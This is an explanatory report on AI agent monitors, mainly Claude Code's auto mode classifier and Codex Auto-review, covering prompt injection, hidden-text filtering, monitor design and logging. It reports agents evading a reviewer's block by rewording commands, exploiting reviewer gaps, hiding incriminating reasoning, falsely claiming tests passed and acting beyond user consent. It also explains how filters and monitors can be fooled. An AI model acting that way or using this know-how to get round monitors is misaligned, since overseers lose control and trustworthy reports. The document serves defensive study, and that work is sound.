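In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Showing it more tool outputs would not have made clear what the user meant.

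Later versions require more specific consent. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite. Codex has a menu where the user can approve one denied action for one retry. The reviewer considers that approval but can still refuse.

### What the monitor loses without tool outputs

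The main drawback of a narrow view is that the monitor can't determine where a value came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the jobs running on a shared computer cluster, then tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier receives the user's request and the cancel command but not the list of jobs, so it can't determine whether the agent found abc123 in the list or made it up, or whether the job belongs to the user.

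Auto mode would block this command because the user never identified the job. Blocking it is sensible when a mistake could destroy a colleague's work, though this also stops an agent that has picked the right job.

The current rules cover a similar case. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the classifier's copy of the conversation doesn't include the variable's value, the classifier blocks the command. The agent can clear the block by writing out the exact path. The classifier can then read, in the command itself, the same path that the computer will delete.

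The classifier can catch many dangerous actions without the missing outputs. If instructions in a planted file lead the agent to try to send the project's secret keys to an unfamiliar web address, the command is unauthorised because the user never asked for the keys to leave the computer.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs, but the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the decision with its own description of events. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

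This is useful evidence that more text can make a monitor worse even when nobody has planted anything in it. But it comes from a small test set and one classifier, and whether an action is overeager depends mainly on what the user authorised. A monitor that read more might have done better on a set of actions aimed at the wrong job or the wrong database.

The agent still reads the tool outputs that the classifier doesn't, so it can still be hijacked. Anthropic added the probe because a hijacked agent might propose an action that the classifier allows.

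### Why OpenAI's reviewer reads more

OpenAI's design runs Codex in a sandbox, which sets fixed limits on the files its commands can change and whether they can use the network. Commands that stay within those limits run without review. When Codex needs to go beyond them, it asks for permission, and a separate agent decides.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that constant permission prompts make people less safe. Some users switch off the sandbox. Others write very broad exceptions, and a sizeable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command starting with "python". Users also approve commands they don't understand.

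OpenAI gives a separate reason for not letting Codex approve its own requests. An agent whose job is to finish a task may treat a boundary as one more obstacle. A reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, so OpenAI can test and improve the reviewer's decisions more easily.

The reviewer is supposed to block actions in which Codex follows instructions from untrusted content against the user's wishes. Reading tool outputs helps it do this because they can contain those instructions. In the cancelled-job example, the reviewer might receive the list of jobs and check who owned abc123, but it would also receive any text other people had put in that list.

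Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times, so Auto-review cut interruptions by a factor of more than 200.

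They also report these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests approved, out of those that users had approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions refused | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt-injection cases refused | 99.3% |
| Attack sessions in the hard version of MonitoringBench with at least one refusal | 96.1% |

The 99.1% figure shows that the reviewer rarely gets in the way. It is weaker evidence that the reviewer makes good decisions, because users approve almost everything. Some of its refusals may have been correct.

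The prompt-injection figure covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues also included destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The figure from MonitoringBench, a benchmark for testing monitors, is generous because refusing any action in a session counts as catching the attack.

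A monitor can evidently read some tool outputs and still refuse most of the actions that planted text leads to. But the published figure doesn't separate text written for the agent from text written for the reviewer, and text written for the reviewer is the particular danger of letting a monitor read more. OpenAI's testers found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The company says it is working on fixes but doesn't expect a system of this kind to provide guarantees.

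Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but these rates aren't comparable enough to rank the two products. OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, and OpenAI's sandbox also changes which actions its reviewer has to judge.

### People who could read the command and approved it

The alternative to both products is a person, who can read everything on the screen. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

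The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

The testers refused 143 commands, and only six of those had got past auto mode. Auto mode alone would have caught 937 commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total to 943. Having a tired person approve every action in addition to the monitor would therefore add very little.

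The testers were paid to work on somebody else's code and had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting a real project. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points is large enough that more careful users probably wouldn't close it.

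People do look closely at some questions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. An operator could ask people to review only plans and the few actions that the monitor refuses.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. Flagged sessions are also not typical of all sessions.

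### Adding facts instead of more transcript

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research attack it for two weeks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The additions included whether a code repository was public, whether a project contained unsaved work, and clearer rules on where sensitive data could go.

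Apollo repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the changes will help elsewhere, because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic changed the rules and the context together, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

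Apollo Research also lists the choices a monitor's developers must make about authorisation and trust. A monitor needs information on whether data is secret or merely internal, whether its destination is public, and whether a system is in development or already serving customers. These are facts about the environment, and an agent's explanation of its own action is a poor source for them.

The added context is valuable because outsiders have little control over its wording. A repository's visibility has only a few possible values, and Claude Code checks it directly. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks whether any such work exists and reports the result to the monitor. The monitor gets the information it needs to decide without reading web pages, logs or the agent's account of them.

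An operator can extend this by attaching notes to tool results. The classifier treats these notes as coming from the application. In the cancelled-job example, the operator could add a note confirming that abc123 belongs to the user. The operator should build such notes from verified fields, because repeating free text from the result would bring back the exposure that Anthropic removed.

Some newer inputs do contain free text. The classifier now receives the project's CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that an automated account tried to rewrite in February 2026. Maintainers should review changes to this file as carefully as changes to the monitor's own rules. When one agent finishes work for another, the classifier also reads that agent's final report, which could repeat text from a page the agent visited.

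Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. The description of the classifier's inputs applies when Claude Code itself sends the request to the classifier, but in many sessions Anthropic's server now does the checking. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs' July 2026 comparison of auto mode and Auto-review. Trajectory Labs tested each setup on 72 scenarios in which planted text was meant to make an agent do something harmful, such as leak data or commit fraud. It ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per setup. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios, and Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model that was not part of the comparison.

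| Agent | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode had the better final result, but these figures can't show that a narrow view protects a monitor better. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so it had almost nothing left to stop. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it would be two successes in 2,160 attempts.

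Auto-review had far more attacks to stop. With it, the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell about 69%, from 137 to 42. Anthropic didn't report how many of the remaining 42 involved a wrong approval and how many never reached the reviewer, which examines only requests to cross a boundary. Without that breakdown, we can't say whether reading tool outputs made the reviewer more vulnerable.

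The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, a true rate as high as 0.4% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. But each of the 72 scenarios was repeated ten times, and the repeats may not be independent. If each scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent tests, and a true rate of about 4% would be just as likely to produce no successes.

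The comparison was also soon out of date. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new version could change them. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time, by Rehberger's count.

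### Matching the view to the threat

A narrow view suits actions that are dangerous whatever the reason for them, such as sending secret keys to an unknown address or deleting shared storage. The monitor can compare the command with the user's request, and text planted in a web page can't enter its input directly. A narrow view should also be enough for most overeager actions, where the hard part is deciding what the user agreed to.

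When an agent takes an ordinary action on what might be the wrong object, the monitor needs information about where the object's name came from. The safest information to give it is a verified fact, such as who owns a job. If no such fact is available, the operator can show the monitor the relevant tool output, as OpenAI does, or have the monitor check with the user. Checking with the user makes most sense for irreversible actions.

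A monitor needs to read much more to catch deception. An agent that reports tests it never ran may never propose a dangerous command, and an agent that splits harmful work into small steps can make each request look routine. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that secretly pursues its own goals, because such a model could disguise its request or do everything inside the sandbox, where its actions are not reviewed. Auto mode has a similar gap, since edits to the project's own files normally skip its classifier.

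The agent's reasoning can reveal an intention that its actions don't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Anthropic also points out that a monitor that ignores reasoning can still catch a model that hides its motives, as long as its action breaks a rule. An operator worried about both cases therefore needs one monitor that reads the reasoning and one that ignores it.

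The wide monitor will read everything that strangers and the agent have written, so its approval should carry little weight. An operator can let it raise alarms or stop a session, but not lift the narrow monitor's blocks. Planted text might then keep the wide monitor from raising an alarm, but it could not get a blocked action approved. The drawback is more false alarms, because each monitor adds its own. If each wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless actions, the two together could stop up to 0.8%.

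## Which defences remove hidden text or limit its effect?

Ordinary software can remove nearly all invisible characters, and it can find most text that isn't displayed by comparing a file's contents with what appears on screen. No known method reliably stops a planted sentence from influencing a model that reads it, so an operator also needs a pipeline that limits the harm when a monitor's verdict is wrong or missing.

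### Removing invisible characters

The simplest filter deletes every tag character. In *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, explains how such a filter can fail, using the example of a Java filter that people often recommend online. That filter makes only one pass through the text, and it also mistakenly keeps the first and last code points of the tag range.

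One pass isn't enough in Java, which stores text as UTF-16 and splits every code point above U+FFFF into two units, a high surrogate and a low surrogate. If the text contains two high surrogates followed by two low ones, the middle two can form a tag character, which the filter deletes. The outer two are then side by side and form a new tag character at a position the filter has already passed. AWS's corrected version also deletes unpaired surrogates and repeats until a pass changes nothing. One pass is enough in Python because it doesn't join leftover surrogates this way.

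A filter can also miss hidden text by running too early. Web pages and many data formats can represent an invisible tag character as a code made of ordinary digits and punctuation. A filter that reads the raw file finds only visible characters, and the invisible ones appear when the next program decodes the file. The same thing happens with compressed archives. The operator should therefore filter the text after all decoding, just before the model receives it. If the monitor can open archives itself, its tool outputs need filtering too.

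Here is a harmless example of what a filter removes. The line consists of "Noon", "Hi" in tag characters, a Welsh flag, an emoji of a woman at a laptop, and a Hindi letter combination, with a space before each of the last three. The laptop emoji and the Hindi both contain a zero-width joiner.

| Part of the line | Code points before | After deleting everything invisible | After a selective filter |
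|---|---|---|---|
| "Noon" and three spaces | 7 | 7, unchanged | 7, unchanged |
| "Hi" in tag characters | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Welsh flag | 7 | 1, a plain black flag | 7, unchanged |
| Woman at a laptop | 3 | 2, a woman and a separate laptop | 3, unchanged |
| Hindi letter combination | 4 | 3, with a different shape | 4, unchanged |
| Whole line | 23 | 13 | 21 |

Both filters remove the hidden word, but the one that deletes every invisible character also damages three legitimate pieces of text. Graves warns that this damages emojis and Indic scripts, and recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages need. A selective filter could keep tags only in the three standard flag sequences, and joiners only where a script or emoji uses them. Nobody can spell a message with three fixed flags, but someone could still hide a little information by including or omitting joiners in Hindi text. A long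 instruction would need many joiners.

Filters need testing on ordinary text as well as on attacks. AWS's Java sample, for example, deletes some visible characters because its check for unpaired surrogates uses only the last four hexadecimal digits of each code point. It would treat U+2D800, a rare Chinese character, as half of a pair.

If a filter cleans the text silently, the monitor also loses the hidden characters, which may be the best evidence that someone is trying to deceive it. The filter can report how many characters it removed and where, in fixed wording that the file's author can't influence. AWS also describes a setting in its service that blocks such text instead of cleaning it, and advises checking for false alarms first.

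Character filtering is fast and takes little compute, but it removes only invisible characters. Instructions in white text, images, code comments and logs still get through.

### Comparing the text with the page

Software can find undisplayed text by extracting the words from a file, using OCR to read an image of the displayed page, and looking for words that appear only in the extracted text. Researchers had earlier used a similar comparison to catch websites that showed search engines different content than they showed visitors.

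*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) makes this comparison for PDF files and web pages. It splits the extracted text into blocks and compares each with ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review. A small language model does the matching, so the wording can vary somewhat. When a block looks suspicious, PhantomLint runs OCR on an image of the smallest part of the page that contains it. It raises an alarm only if the suspicious words are missing from the OCR output.

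Starting with suspicious phrases saves time and prevents many false alarms. An article about prompt injection may visibly quote dozens of attacks, and a filter that only searched the text would flag them all. PhantomLint ignores these quotations because OCR can read them too.

| Files tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 26 files made for the test, covering nine ways of hiding text | All detected |
| 113 real files with a hidden prompt, mostly CVs and preprints | All detected, at least in part |
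| 6 real files with a visible prompt | No alarms |
| 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025 | 3 false alarms (0.092%) |

The false-positive rate is low enough for practical use, since a person could check three papers in a few minutes. OCR errors caused all three false alarms, two near non-English letters and one in very small type.

The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence, because Murray found most of the real files by searching the web for phrases much like those on PhantomLint's list. We can't tell from the test how well the tool would detect unfamiliar wording. An attacker who paraphrased the request might get past the first step, and PhantomLint would then never compare that block with the page. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in a handful of accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in the copies Murray downloaded. The papers' authors may have deleted the prompts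 by then, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

An operator could drop the phrase list and flag every difference. This would catch new wording but also flag collapsed menus, labels for screen readers and the invisible text layer in scanned documents. A compromise is to give the differences to a separate model that decides only whether the hidden words address an AI. The hidden text could also manipulate that model, so its answer should be able to add an alarm but not cancel one.

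The comparison also depends on the extraction software. Murray found that some PDF tools skip text in switched-off layers or beyond the edge of the page, although ChatGPT could still read it. PhantomLint therefore switches on all the layers and enlarges the page before extracting text. Otherwise, the comparison could miss text that the monitor reads.

OCR stands in for a human reader here, but it can detect text that no person would notice. Murray's OCR software, for example, could read letters just one brightness level away from a white background. PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR so that it misses the text there, as a person would.

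PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole ICML set. That is acceptable for a conference that has weeks to check papers, but far too slow for a monitor that approves each action before it runs. The method also can't detect words that are part of a picture, because they were never in the extracted text. It doesn't cover comments and logs either, because their text is visible to people even though they don't read it.

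### Giving the person and the monitor the same view

A simpler rule is to let a person view exactly what the monitor received. For a document, this means the extracted text, with each invisible character shown as a visible code. For an image, it means the resized copy, as Trail of Bits recommended.

This rule covers every channel, but it helps only when somebody looks. People already approve most permission prompts without much thought, so showing them an extra page of raw text each time would achieve little. The raw text is more useful for investigating alarms and for checking a random sample of approvals. Faint lettering would still be hard to see in the resized copy, so the viewing tool should let people increase the contrast.

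An operator can also give the monitor only what a person would see. Software can turn each page of a submitted paper into a picture, run OCR and send the extracted text to the monitor. This removes most hidden text without anyone having to detect it. The operator loses links and some accuracy in tables and formulas, and still has to deal with faint text that OCR can read. The method wouldn't suit a malware scanner, which has to inspect the parts of a file that nobody sees.

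### Marking untrusted text

Untrusted text that remains after filtering still has to enter the model's context. In 2024, Microsoft researchers introduced spotlighting, a group of techniques to help a model distinguish that text from its instructions. The most basic version puts markers before and after the text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between the markers.

An attacker who knows the closing marker can copy it into the file, as the developer of the Gaslight malware tried to do. The operator can prevent this with a new random marker for each file. The operator can also mark the text throughout, for example by replacing every space with a rare symbol, so that "Lunch is at noon" becomes "Lunch^is^at^noon". Because the symbol appears in every part of the file, no planted sentence can appear to come after the end. The operator has to remove the symbol from the original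 text first, or an attacker could use it to cause confusion. A third version encodes the whole text, which makes it look very different from an instruction but requires a model that can decode it accurately.

Marking adds little overhead and works for any channel that delivers text. It can't be applied in the same way to words inside a screenshot, because the software doesn't handle those words as characters. It also relies on the model to follow the marks, and Ye and colleagues' tests of role tags give reason to doubt that it will. Marking can make an attack less likely to succeed, but it can't prevent the model from following instructions in the marked text.

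### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy". The system's operator ranks above the user, and the user ranks above text from tools and web pages. The model trains on examples in which these sources conflict and learns to follow the higher-ranked one.

Developers now also train models against automated attackers. OpenAI built one called GPT-Red and tested it on a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A model that resists human testers may therefore still be vulnerable to a good automated attacker.

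OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23%. It kept to the ranking of instructions in 99.99% of the direct tests, where a user tried to override the operator. Gray Swan's outside test, which used 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in the year, was harder. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an 8.5% chance of at least one success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

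Counting 15 attempts instead of one explains part of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Differences between the attacks probably explain the rest. Failures fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's tests but only three- to fourfold in Gray Swan's. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so Astra may have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red's attacks. Gray Swan's result is the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, although its fixed set of attacks was collected before Astra's release and so can't include any designed for Astra.

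The choice of model matters too. Bao, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the results for two other models from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card published in October. Together with Astra's result, they work out like this:

| Model | Indirect injections resisted | Successful attacks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 2 |
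| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | 29 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.80% | 42 |

If OpenAI used comparable attacks in both months, Luna fails about 20 times as often as Astra. Monitors check many actions, so operators are often tempted to run them on a cheaper model. These results are a good reason to test the cheaper model rather than rely on the figures for the company's best one.

Anthropic's models have improved as well. Anthropic reported the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark when it released Mythos 5, and later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect injection. But newer models don't always improve in every respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November summary of its next models, in which the company reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" that led it to adjust what the models refuse. A jailbreak is a user's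 own attempt to get past a model's safety training, so this isn't evidence about hidden text, but it does show why operators should repeat their tests after each update.

Training can in principle defend every channel, including images, but an operator who buys access to a model can do little of it. Training can also make a model too suspicious. According to Bao, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 models sometimes mistook genuine obstacles in a test for prompt injections. A monitor that made this mistake might dismiss a real warning in a log as an attack.

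### Why good results for agents do not carry over to monitors

Nearly all these results come from counting harmful actions by agents. Developers train models to avoid actions such as stealing data, no matter who asks, so an attacker has to overcome that training as well as the ranking of instructions. But "allow" is a normal answer for a monitor, and no safety training discourages it.

Willison describes a test in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 read incoming email and had access to a file of secrets. Nobody extracted the secrets in 6,000 attempts. The agent's instructions included a short list of things it must never do because of an email, such as revealing passwords or running commands. A monitor's operator can't write a list like that, because the monitor has to approve harmless files, and approving a dangerous file looks the same as approving a harmless one.

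Planted text can also mislead a monitor without instructing it. A model that ranks every instruction correctly could still believe a false claim such as "The security team approved this file on Monday." In Pandey and Bhujang's tests on security logs, false claims of authority fooled the model far more often than orders to ignore earlier instructions. A benchmark made up mainly of planted commands would miss most of that weakness.

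Agent tests also count a refusal as a good result, since an agent that stops work hasn't leaked anything. But an attacker may want a monitor to refuse. An attacker may also be able to submit a file to a monitor repeatedly. VentureBeat reported that attackers had a 57.1% chance of success within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, even with extra safeguards.

To find out how a monitor performs, its operator has to test it on both dangerous and harmless files, each with and without planted text. The operator should count how many verdicts change in each direction and how many files get no verdict. The planted text should include false claims as well as commands, and some of it should be new to the people who tuned the monitor.

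### When the monitor gives no usable verdict

A pipeline should accept only an exact, complete answer and treat everything else as unresolved:

| What the monitor returns | How the pipeline should treat it |
|---|---|
| "Allow", after reading the whole file | Allowed |
| "Block" | Blocked |
| "Allow", after the software cut the file short | Unresolved |
| A refusal or an error | Unresolved |
| Nothing before the time limit | Unresolved |
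| Two different verdicts, or a verdict in the wrong format | Unresolved |

The monitor should give its verdict in a separate field with only two permitted values. Software that searches the whole reply for the word "allow" can misread the verdict, because a monitor that correctly reports an injection may quote text that contains that word.

An unresolved file should stay where it is until another check reaches a verdict. Asking the same model again is a poor way to get one. Suppose a monitor refuses to assess a malicious file 95% of the time and wrongly allows it 5% of the time. If the pipeline queries the monitor up to five times and accepts the first verdict, the file's chance of approval rises from 5% to about 23%. Cohen's test of several models on the same malware suggests that a different company's model is a better second check.

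Holding files takes staff time. If a service checks 20,000 files a day and 0.5% are unresolved, staff have to review 100 files, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. An attacker could create a backlog on purpose, so the operator may want to limit how many unresolved files one sender can have in the queue.

OpenAI applied a strict version of this rule internally. According to the Astra card, the company required monitoring for every Astra model that could use tools, and it paused any noncompliant work until that work met this requirement and the other new safeguards.

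The pipeline also has to account for what an agent does after a refusal. In one OpenAI test, each session began just after Auto-review blocked an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of sessions, usually by sending a very similar command. In 0.3% of sessions, it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup. Astra did neither. A pipeline can count similar requests together, so that rewording a blocked command doesn't give an agent unlimited new chances.

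These rules cover refusals and overload from any channel, but they don't help when a monitor reads the whole file and confidently returns the wrong answer.

### Checks that do not read natural language

Planted instructions can't affect software that doesn't interpret language. A network rule that lets an agent contact only five approved addresses will block an upload to any other address, regardless of the monitor's verdict. A package checker can reject an installation script in a package that doesn't need one. Static analysis tools also help, mainly by flagging suspicious code.

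Each rule covers only the danger it was written for, and strict rules block legitimate work. A rule that limits network access to approved addresses doesn't help if the attacker can receive data through one of them. No rule can decide whether a scientific paper is good or an advertisement is honest, so rules give less protection to monitors that make these judgements.

Willison still advises against using AI systems where an injection could cause irreversible damage, even though training has made the attacks much harder. An operator can follow this advice by making more actions reversible. If a deleted folder stays recoverable for 30 days, a wrong approval leads to an afternoon of repairs instead of lost data.

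### Logs that the agent cannot edit

An auditor needs a record that the agent couldn't have changed. The software that runs the agent should write this record and send it to a separate system where the agent's account can't edit or delete anything. A log file in the agent's working folder doesn't meet this standard, even if the agent has no reason to touch it.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and a change to the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 10, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 11. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every hash after the edit, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to another system.

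The record should contain the original file, the cleaned text or resized image that the monitor received, how much of the file the monitor read, the model version and the exact reply. An auditor can then find out whether a hidden instruction reached the monitor and run the same check again. Keeping these records requires more storage and creates a new collection of sensitive data, because the files may contain passwords or private messages.

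Protecting a log preserves what the agent wrote but doesn't make it true. A false claim that "all tests passed" stays in the log, along with the command output that contradicts it. The agent's recorded reasoning may not reveal much either. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. According to OpenAI's summary in Mowshowitz's post, GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at evading that kind of monitoring in some tests.

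A protected log also preserves any planted instructions word for word. If the operator later asks an AI model to investigate the incident, the model will read those instructions, so the log needs the same filtering and marking as any other untrusted file.
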